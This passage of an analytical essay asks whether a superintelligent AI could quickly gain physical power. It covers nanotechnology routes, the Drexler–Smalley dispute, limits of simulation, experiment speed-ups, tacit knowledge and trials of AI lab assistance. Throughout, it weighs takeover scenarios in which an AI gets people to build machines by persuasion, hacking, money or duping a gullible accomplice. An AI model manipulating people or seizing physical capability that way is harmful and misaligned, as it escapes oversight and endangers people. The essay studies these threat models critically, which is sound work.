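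A machine also has many parts. Suppose a simple one needs ten new proteins, and each design independently has an 11% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is about one in four billion. If each design has a 70% chance, roughly the rate GPT-6.2 achieved when it redesigned parts of existing nanobodies, the chance that all ten work is about 3%. At 99% per design, it is 90%. A bacterial ribosome has more than 50 proteins, and with 50 parts at 99% each, the chance that all of them work is only 60%.

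An engineer would avoid these odds by testing the parts one at a time. With an 11% success rate, each protein would take about nine attempts, so around 90 tests would yield all ten. A laboratory could do this, but the mail-order scenario has only an accomplice with a beaker, who could not tell the AI which proteins had failed. The AI would therefore need designs far more reliable than today's, and the GPT-6.2 result doesn't show whether a superintelligence could produce them.

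Chemists have made some progress towards step 4 by other means. The essay *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes a British team's molecular arm, which picks up a cargo molecule, swings it across and sets it down. The arm responds to chemical changes, such as a change in the solution's acidity, so an outside signal can control a molecular machine. However, the arm only moves one molecule from one side to the other and doesn't build anything.

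Sound would be a crude way to control the machines. A 10-kilohertz tone in water has a wavelength of about 15 centimetres, millions of times the size of a protein, so every machine in the beaker would receive practically the same signal. A speaker could not direct them individually, though that might not matter if they all did the same job.

### Drexler and Smalley

In step 5, the AI moves from proteins to non-biological machines. Proteins are soft, and most work in water, while the machines Drexler proposed are stiff and dry. The best-known dispute about whether such machines could exist was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon.

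Smalley made two objections to molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site at once to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many manipulators because they are also made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would often bond to the manipulator and not come off.

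Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. An assembler would bring one reactive molecule up to a surface in the right position, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) and ribosomes both work without fingers.

In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison and used it against Drexler. He wrote that precise control of a reaction takes a large, complicated arrangement of atoms around it, or "something very much like an enzyme". He added that enzymes work in water, and that life in water makes wood and bone but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his assemblers would work like a factory, with conveyors and positioning devices under computer control, rather than like enzymes in a solution. The essay *Grey goo is unlikely* uses Smalley's passage about controlling reactions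 against Yudkowsky's nanobots.

Smalley and Drexler each had a point that the other did not really answer. The fingers in Smalley's argument were a poor description of Drexler's design. But Drexler's best evidence that molecular machines work came from biology, which has the limits that Smalley described. Smalley's argument therefore applies to the fifth step of the mail-order scenario, where a wet machine has to produce the first dry one, but not to the first four, which need only proteins in water.

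Life in water is a little more versatile than Smalley allowed, because proteins can shape hard materials. Single-celled algae called diatoms grow intricate silica shells, and some bacteria make tiny magnets. But a silica shell is far less precise than a machine part with every atom in its intended place.

### Attempts to place carbon atoms

Researchers have also tried to develop Drexler's machines directly, without proteins. Their main idea was diamondoid mechanosynthesis, in which a tool would use mechanical force to place carbon atoms on a growing piece of diamond. The computational physicist titotal traced what became of this research because Yudkowsky had described an AI that would kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicating machines made of this sort of material.

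The Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s under the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, and nearly everyone involved worked on theory. It planned to place atoms, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023.

One of the collaboration's papers shows why the first stage was difficult. It modelled a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. Friction is no use at this scale, so the tool has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond. titotal compares it to a bricklayer who can only move bricks by gluing them to his hand. In the simulation, pressing the pair onto the surface was easy, but the pair tended to come away with the tool when it withdrew. Placement failed in four out of five runs with a germanium tip and in every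 run with a silicon one. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. The model also showed that two such tools would fuse if their tips met, which is a serious problem for a factory that needs many of them side by side.

The only experimental group, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got as far as testing this. After ten months it had a few blurred images of diamond and switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare and image. titotal concluded that placing even one pair of atoms had proved too hard and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

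That conclusion is partly out of date. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a researcher at CBN Nano Technologies explains that academic papers on the subject had stopped in 2011 because the work had moved into patent applications. The company published its first experimental paper in August 2025. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Kirby (2026) reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and then bonding further pairs on top of them. In 2023, Moriarty had told titotal that nobody had yet used such instruments to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes tools that can remove atoms from silicon as well as add them, using only simple up-and-down movements, and treats manufactured products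 as an eventual aim.

So researchers can now do what titotal said was too hard, though on silicon rather than diamond. This is still very far from a factory. At one pair of atoms per second, a single tool would need about 16 billion years to assemble 20 micrograms of carbon. Making anything useful would take huge numbers of tools working at once, so the idea depends on machines that build more machines.

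This work also lends little support to the mail-order route, because it relies on large precision instruments and a team of more than 30 people. titotal doubts that a protein machine would help, and asks why a tool would work better when held by something soft and wobbly than under precise computer control.

Supporters of nanotechnology have a poor record of forecasting. In 1986 Drexler predicted assemblers within 30 years, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) attributes the delay to organisation, arguing that governments had lost the ability to run anything like the Manhattan Project and that long waits and hard-to-keep profits deterred private investors. If that is right, an AI that could do the work of thousands of good researchers might remove much of the obstacle. But Moriarty's ten months of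 work with diamond suggest that the material itself also caused some of the difficulty.

### Does one failed route matter?

Yudkowsky never claimed that an AI would have to use this route. After titotal's essay, he said he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, meaning replicators with strong chemical bonds where living things rely on weaker forces. titotal objected that an assembler often needs weak bonds, for the same reason that bricklayers don't put superglue on their gloves. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *One Extinction Scenario*, another supplement to their book, that their own story of an AI takeover isn't a prediction either. They argue that any particular path becomes unlikely after a few choices, but that many paths lead to the same outcome.

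Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* disagreed about how far this protects the general claim. One compared Yudkowsky to a woman who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then says it will hit a sandbar when an engineer shows that the boilers are sound. She could still be right, but her listeners should believe her a little less. Another commenter replied that the original warning was about a saboteur on board, and the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do. The first side had a good answer, which was that if the ten clearest ways to sink the ship all proved impossible, everyone would worry less about the saboteur, so ruling out one of them should reduce the worry somewhat.

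How much the route's failure should count depends on why it failed. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to physical power, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%. If one route fails for a reason that doesn't affect the others, that chance falls only to 87%. But if the failure reveals an obstacle that the other nine share, and each of them now has a 10% chance, it falls to 61%.

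Some of the difficulties apply to only one route. Diamond is hard to image, for example, but another material might be easier. An AI would face others on almost any route, because some designs that look right on a computer fail in the laboratory, and somebody has to find out which ones and why. The difficulties common to most routes are the ones that should lower confidence in the derivation claim. Several commenters suggested engineered organisms as an alternative to nanomachines, but that is a separate question, because a disease could do terrible harm without giving an AI any means of making chips or repairing a power station.

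Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the strongest reply to titotal. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories soon, but he cared about whether a million superintelligences could do so within a few years. He put the chance of something like a very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, which he admitted was little more than a guess, and the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at only 5%. titotal was over 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, but thought the superintelligences would fail in that time because they would have to work at the pace of human laboratory staff or spend years on an automated laboratory.

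Kokotajlo thought such a laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, but he assumed that the million superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants". The original scenario required only a delivery service and one gullible person. An AI that commands a nation already has factories, laboratories and millions of skilled workers, and it would have had to get them through persuasion, money or force before its nanotechnology research produced anything.

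## Can thought and simulation replace experiments?

If an AI thought faster and better than people, it could skip some of the experiments human researchers need and replace others with calculations. For most physical technology it would still have to run some experiments, and those would limit how fast it could develop the technology. Some people expect new machines within weeks of a superintelligence, while others expect to wait years or decades. They disagree mainly about how many experiments would be left and how long they would take.

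### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave a well-known statement of the sceptical view in *Thinkism* (2008). He attacked the idea that a machine smarter than humans would quickly solve all technical problems. He quotes a version of the mail-order protein scenario in which the proteins arrive in two days.

Kelly accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people, but he objects that the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. He calls the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem will solve it "thinkism".

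He thinks this fails for several reasons. Nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data, and "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data". Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks, because they can't run faster than a cell's metabolism. Some questions also need enormous equipment. He writes that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Scientists can run fast simulations of an atom or a cell, but they still have to check them against real atoms and cells, which they can't speed up.

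Kelly concludes that a useful AI has to be embodied in the world, where it can build prototypes and watch them fail. He expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal, but rules out instant discoveries in the first "minute, hour, day or year".

This is a good argument against a two-day route to nanotechnology, but it includes no estimate of how much slower the real route would be. That route could still be much faster than the normal pace of science, so Kelly's advice to relax doesn't follow. His collider example is also too strong. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, so physicists knew what to look for 48 years before experimenters found it in 2012, though they needed the collider to learn that the theorists were right.

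*The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later and shorter version of the essay, adds that persistence often beats brilliance, because some researchers succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. Repeating experiments requires a laboratory, though the need for persistence is itself an odd objection to software, which doesn't get bored.

### Learning more from less

A few months before Kelly's essay, Yudkowsky argued for nearly the opposite view in "That Alien Message". In his story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one night the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern that is a message from a universe outside. People have very little data but a long time to think, and they work out a surprising amount about the senders' physics. Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists use their data wastefully. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering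 general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

A yes-or-no observation can at best halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so 20 such observations can pick out one possibility in a million. People rarely come close to that limit.

But an observation can only separate two theories if they predict measurably different results. For an apple near the ground, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky himself says that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis at that point. Someone watching the apple could list relativity as a candidate, but astronomers needed the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight to choose it over Newton's theory. An engineer has to know which theory is right before relying on it, so a good list of hypotheses doesn't remove the need for a test.

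*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, collects cases in which people had everything they needed for a discovery and missed it. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the 17th century. These cases suggest that an AI could find many inventions in existing data. It's hard to say how many are left, or whether they include the ones an AI would need to build an industry.

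The essay also argues that smarter minds need less information to reach a conclusion. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits. But they had all seen pictures of Napoleon before, so the 168 bits were enough to select his face from memory. They would have been useless to someone who had never seen a picture of him, and a scientist studying a new material is closer to that position.

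### What simulation can replace

A commenter under Kelly's essay suggested simulation as another way to avoid waiting for physical experiments. Biologists, economists and astrophysicists already experiment on detailed digital copies of parts of the world, and an experiment on such a copy is itself thinking. *Think Twice* makes the same point at greater length, arguing that once an AI has verified a model of a process, it can run the model millions of times faster than the process itself.

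Simulation works best when scientists know the laws involved, can measure the starting conditions and have enough computing power for the calculation. The same basic method, density functional theory, has both succeeded and failed with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. It simplifies the calculation by using the overall density of electrons in a material instead of following every electron.

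In 2014 physicists at Jilin University in China calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at up to 204 kelvin, well above the record at the time, if compressed to about two million times atmospheric pressure. The following year a group at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz measured 203 kelvin in compressed hydrogen sulphide. The calculation gave experimenters a very good idea of which material to compress, but they still had to do the experiment.

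In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a lead compound with some copper added, superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Within days, a calculation at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory predicted that its electrons would have features often seen in high-temperature superconductors. But when other laboratories made the material, pure crystals were insulators, and the sudden drop in resistance that had impressed the original team came from an impurity, copper sulphide. The Berkeley calculation used density functional theory, which is unreliable when electrons repel each other strongly, as they do in this compound. More elaborate calculations did give an insulator, but researchers needed real crystals to determine which calculation to trust.

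Researchers use such approximations because exact calculations quickly become too large to carry out. An exact description of 50 interacting electron spins can require about a million billion numbers, and each additional spin doubles the total. For 300 spins, it can require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A smarter AI would probably find better approximations, but it would need measurements to find out where they fail.

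Chaos also limits what simulation can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so better measurements and faster computers extend predictions only a little. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Chaos matters less when an engineer needs an average. A wing designer, for example, needs to know the total drag but not the path of each swirl of air.

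The most common obstacle in biology is missing data. Simulating a cell requires data on how many molecules of each kind it contains and how quickly they react, and biologists have measured only some of this. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, and that the data to train these models is hard to get. AlphaFold shows how much a model can do once laboratories have supplied the data. Forethought estimates that AlphaFold's predictions would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years.

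### How much faster would a project go?

The weapon project with eight years of thinking and two of building, which instant thought made five times faster, is one case of a general formula. Let *f* be the share of a project that consists of thinking, *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up, and *r* the fraction of the physical time that remains. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f*/*s* + (1 − *f*)*r*)

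Without *r*, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program gets when they speed up only part of it.

Take a project of 100 weeks, 40 for thinking and 60 for physical work.

| Thinking speed-up (*s*) | Physical time left (*r*) | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All of it | 64 weeks | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | All of it | 60 weeks | 1.7 |
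| 1,000 | Half | 30 weeks | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | One tenth | 6 weeks | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1/62 | 1 week | 100 |

Thinking ten times faster gives nearly all the benefit that faster thinking alone can bring. Making the AI another hundred times faster saves only four more weeks, and even a millionfold speed-up would leave the 60 weeks of physical work. To finish in one week, the AI would have to cut the physical time about sixty-fold.

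Kelly in effect assumes that *r* stays close to 1, at least in biology and particle physics, while *Think Twice* assumes that a superintelligence could bring it close to zero. Neither assumption is safe, because *r* depends on the experiment and on how much thought goes into designing it. The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of faster thinking, because it treats thinking and physical work as sequential. Many researchers think while an experiment is running, and speeding up that thinking saves no time.

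### Fewer, parallel and shorter trials

*Think Twice* lists four ways to accelerate experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones to run. Their potential effect is easier to see if the 60 weeks of physical work are split into 12 five-week rounds, each depending on the results of the last.

Choosing experiments better reduces the number of rounds. The essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. This is possible in principle. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, but if a single test can show whether a whole group is sound, ten tests are enough, since each halves the number of candidates. This works only if the tests give clear results and the true explanation is among the candidates.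 Real experiments are noisy, and the most instructive ones often fail for a reason nobody had considered.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, an AI can also compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no single investigator could match, and so design a better next experiment. If that cut the 12 rounds to four, the project would take 20 weeks, a fivefold speed-up.

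Parallel trials also reduce the number of rounds needed, because a laboratory can test many guesses at once instead of waiting to see whether the first one worked. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. These would save a lot of time but require more equipment. An AI that lacks physical capability can't fill a warehouse with robots, so parallel trials would help it less than they would help a rich laboratory, which limits their support for the derivation claim.

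The essay supports its optimism by citing the Second World War, when, by its estimate, innovation ran three or four times faster than before. It attributes the speedup to larger budgets, more scientists, harder work and closer contact between brilliant people. An AI could supply the last three by copying itself. But the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of them to build and run its plants, so the war is at least as good an example of what extra physical work can do.

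Each round can often be shortened too. Engineers, for example, heat components to make them age faster. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions double in speed with every ten-degree rise, so a part kept 60 degrees hotter than normal ages about 64 times faster. This is the sixty-fold cut in the table, provided the heat doesn't cause a failure that would never happen in normal use. The method doesn't work for experiments on mice or people, who wouldn't survive that much heat.

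Experiments on small samples can also be quick. *Think Twice* suggests that instead of dropping weights from a tower, an AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber and repeat the experiment thousands of times. That would work for measuring gravity, but testing a speck of steel would not show how well a large structure holds together, because the structure is likely to crack at its welds and the speck has none.

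Medical researchers shorten trials by measuring an early sign of success instead of survival, but the early sign can be badly misleading. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70%, and there were plausible reasons to think it would prevent heart attacks. In a trial of some 15,000 patients, more people died among those who took it than among those who did not, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. A smarter researcher might have been more suspicious of HDL, but the deaths in the trial settled the question.

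Even a designer who got everything right the first time would normally want one real test. With rounds of five weeks, the project would then take just over five weeks, about 20 times faster than before. Finishing in one week would also require making that single round five times shorter.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics needs no apparatus, so *f* is close to 1 and faster thinking should translate almost directly into faster results. If thinking takes up 99% of a project and becomes a thousand times faster, the project goes 91 times faster with no change in the other 1%. AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where it has proved major conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to settle. Hall notes that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but checking a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system.

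That difference affects training as well as research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on models that made many attempts and learned from quick, reliable feedback. In biology the feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. So AI is probably further ahead in mathematics both because each project needs less physical work and because a model can practise millions of times without a laboratory.

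In the laboratory sciences, ideas now seem to be arriving faster than researchers can test them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

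These are impressions, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer backlog also doesn't mean science has slowed down. A laboratory that picks the best five of 50 untested ideas may do better than one that has only five. Still, the result is what the formula predicts when *s* rises and *r* barely moves. Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

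Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates the difference between fields by combining records of 207,000 research sessions with a survey and an economic model. In the model, today's AI, if fully used, would take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. If those hours fell to zero and nothing else changed, projects would go 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast. The model's own results are very close to this, at 1.41 times the output in chemistry and 2.02 times in statistics, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a trade-press summary.

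The gap widens in a hypothetical scenario where AI does all the non-physical work. Output rises 15- to 16-fold in the most computational fields but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take about 40% of researchers' time. The simple formula gives a maximum gain of 2.5-fold for a project that is 40% physical. Anthropic's figure can be higher because it measures total output on a fixed budget, and money saved on thinking presumably pays for more laboratory work.

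Both figures may overstate the speedup. As Radar Digital points out, the model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. It also measures people's hours, and a culture that grows in an incubator for three weeks takes very little of anyone's time. A biologist might spend 40% of the working week at the bench on a project where 80% of the calendar time is spent waiting for cells to grow. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would then finish the project at most 1.25 times as fast.

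### Estimates of the overall effect

Economists ask how much more a factory or farm would produce with one more worker or field. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence. He calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence" and expects it to be low wherever something else is scarce. The other factors he lists include the speed of the outside world, the need for data, chaos and other kinds of complexity, human rules and the laws of physics. Like Kelly, he cites particle physics, where a shortage of accelerator data may leave a superintelligence with little to do.

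Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. He thinks intelligence gradually gets around the other constraints, for example by inventing better experimental methods. If physical work takes up 40% of a biology project, going ten times faster means cutting the physical time to a quarter, or to an eighth if physical work takes up 80%. Either seems achievable for laboratory work with enough equipment and good planning, but much harder for a trial that has to follow patients for years. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker also questions whether faster research would keep building on itself or level off once AI had collected the easy results.

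Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call for urgent preparation for a possible intelligence explosion. But they say that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, creating supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. They give no probability for this.

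Forethought is more confident. It thinks a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, even after allowing for experiments. It estimates that this would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort if thinking were all that mattered, and multiplies that by ten to account for physical obstacles, giving 10,000-fold. Even in its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which seems to be far more than enough.

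The factor of ten is an assumption, and the speed-up formula shows why it is doubtful. If the physical time doesn't change, no increase in thinking will make up for it, whether 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold. Extra effort helps only to the extent that it lowers *r*, which Forethought argues it would. With thinking so abundant, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results, and there would be a strong incentive to buy more equipment and run more trials. That is a reasonable case for a large cut in physical time, but it doesn't establish how large.

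Forethought also argues that slow fields need not prevent a century's worth of overall progress, because most of that progress could come from mathematics, computer science and areas that rely on simulation. This argument works for progress averaged over all of technology, but it is much less relevant to an AI that needs one particular thing, such as a sensor that survives outdoors or an alloy that doesn't crack, because the AI has to wait for the tests that thing requires.

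## Who would build and test the prototypes?

Even an AI that chose its experiments perfectly would need a person or machine to carry them out and build the prototypes. Bostrom expects it to get this labour through hacking, persuasion or money, and he thinks one person's help would probably be enough until it had machines of its own. Whether one person is enough depends on what that person already knows how to do and how much of the rest an AI could teach them remotely.

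### Machines, helpers and hired firms

An industrial robot can repeat a movement thousands of times with less variation than a person can, but people have to load it and clear its jams.

Automated laboratories are probably the most useful machines for an AI to borrow, since computers already control them. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one. Over six rounds, the model designed about 36,000 small reactions, used each round's results to improve the next, and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Staff prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines.

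This project suited robots because every reaction meant moving small amounts of liquid into a plastic plate. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that automation still covers a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He added that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. A robot that handles liquids also cannot help fit a lens and a rubber seal into a housing.

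A robotic laboratory also has to identify what it has made. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed the X-ray data and argued that the software had misinterpreted much of it and that the laboratory had made no new materials.

A human helper can solder a wire, drive to a shop and notice a smell of burning, but the pliable accomplice Bostrom describes may have no experience of soldering.

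A customer can get round this problem by paying a machine shop or contract laboratory, which supplies trained people together with the equipment they are used to. The customer doesn't need to understand how they do the work. OpenAI used a company in this way to test its protein designs. But a firm sells what it already knows how to make, and it usually sends back a part or a table of results without telling the customer what its staff noticed during the work.

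### What written instructions leave out

In the 1950s and 1960s, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. He called such know-how tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was cycling. A rider stays upright by steering into each fall, and how sharply they need to turn depends on their speed. Few riders could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

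The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) gave a definition of tacit knowledge that is easier to apply to laboratories: whatever scientists can pass on in person but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or words. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters for an AI, because asking the right questions could remove only the second obstacle.

Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The laser was small, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that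 already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

Even visits often weren't enough, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One developer had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another scientist realised, only because of his previous experience, that a laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

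Some instructions were also stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them precisely. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

This is strong evidence that the papers were not enough, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was manual skill. Some of it was deliberately kept secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always included enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some of it was physics that a better theorist might have worked out. Rivalry between the British universities also hindered the work, and Collins estimated that sharing the solution to the electrode problem could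 have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. An AI directing several teams could pass such a solution between them.

Manual skill mattered in a dispute about sapphire. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, but for about 20 years Western laboratories could not reproduce their figures. According to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), the failure fuelled mistrust between the two sides. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after exchange visits with the Moscow group. The crystal hung from a fine thread, which the Russians sometimes greased by running it across the nose. The result depended on the type of thread, how the experimenters clamped it and how much grease was on it.

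Other knowledge comes only from testing. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes one of several examples in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). From 1916 to 1926, two engineers at Stanford systematically varied the shape of model propellers and tested many of them in a wind tunnel, because no theory predicted performance well enough for designers to use. Computer models could now replace many of those tests.

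Vincenti's history of aircraft handling is a harder case for an AI. Pilots could feel whether an aeroplane handled well, but designers needed numbers. American engineers and test pilots took about 25 years, until 1943, to translate that feeling into specifications, such as how much harder a pilot should have to pull on the stick in a tighter turn.

### One round with a prototype

Suppose an AI has designed an outdoor sensor for its surveillance system and has one helper, a competent electronics technician. It sends her drawings and a parts list. One connector is out of stock, so she takes a similar one from a drawer and files the housing until it fits. As she tightens the lid, she feels a screw go slack and backs it off a quarter-turn before the thread strips. When she switches the sensor on, the picture flickers whenever her hand is near the cable. She tapes the cable down and the flicker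 stops.

She leaves the sensor on a roof. On the third morning the picture is blurred. By the time she gets up there the sun has dried the lens, but she can see a faint tide mark inside the glass. She writes in her report, "Failed on day 3. Image blurred, possibly moisture."

The AI now has to decide whether the cause was a leaking seal, a bad lens or an electrical fault. The best clue is the slack screw, which the technician felt but left out of the report because it seemed too small to mention. An experienced person would have recognized from the tide mark that water had got in and dried, but in the report it is only a "possibly". The filed housing and the tape were improvised, so the device the AI is reasoning about no longer matches its drawings.

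An AI could recover much of this by tirelessly asking the technician detailed questions after every step, but it couldn't recover what the technician failed to notice. An engineer who had assembled the sensor would probably check the seal first, while the AI might need another three-day test on the roof.

Current models find this kind of decision difficult even with good records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave them the records available at the time, hid what the laboratory did next, and scored their proposals against 20 to 22 criteria based on its actual decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at about 41% each. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. Astra took a median of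 five minutes per task, far less than the weeks that a badly chosen experiment can waste. However, the scores measure agreement with what each laboratory did, which may not always have been the best choice.

Raw evidence is also messier than the evidence in publications. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests that use images selected for scientific papers may miss these problems.

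### Novices with an AI adviser

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether language models can guide novices through laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to complete some standard molecular-biology tasks, without a teacher or a written procedure.

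Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without AI. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, such as learning to grow cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the result surprised many experts.

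Language models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to a model raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Poor manual skill may not fully explain this difference. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, they also suggest that demonstrations may teach laboratory technique better than text.

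A later analysis also found that many failures began before anyone touched the equipment. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that combined planning with bench work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

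The trial is therefore weaker evidence for a tacit-knowledge barrier than it first appeared, and it probably understates what a novice could do with a current model. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, presumably in some cases because they lacked lab experience.

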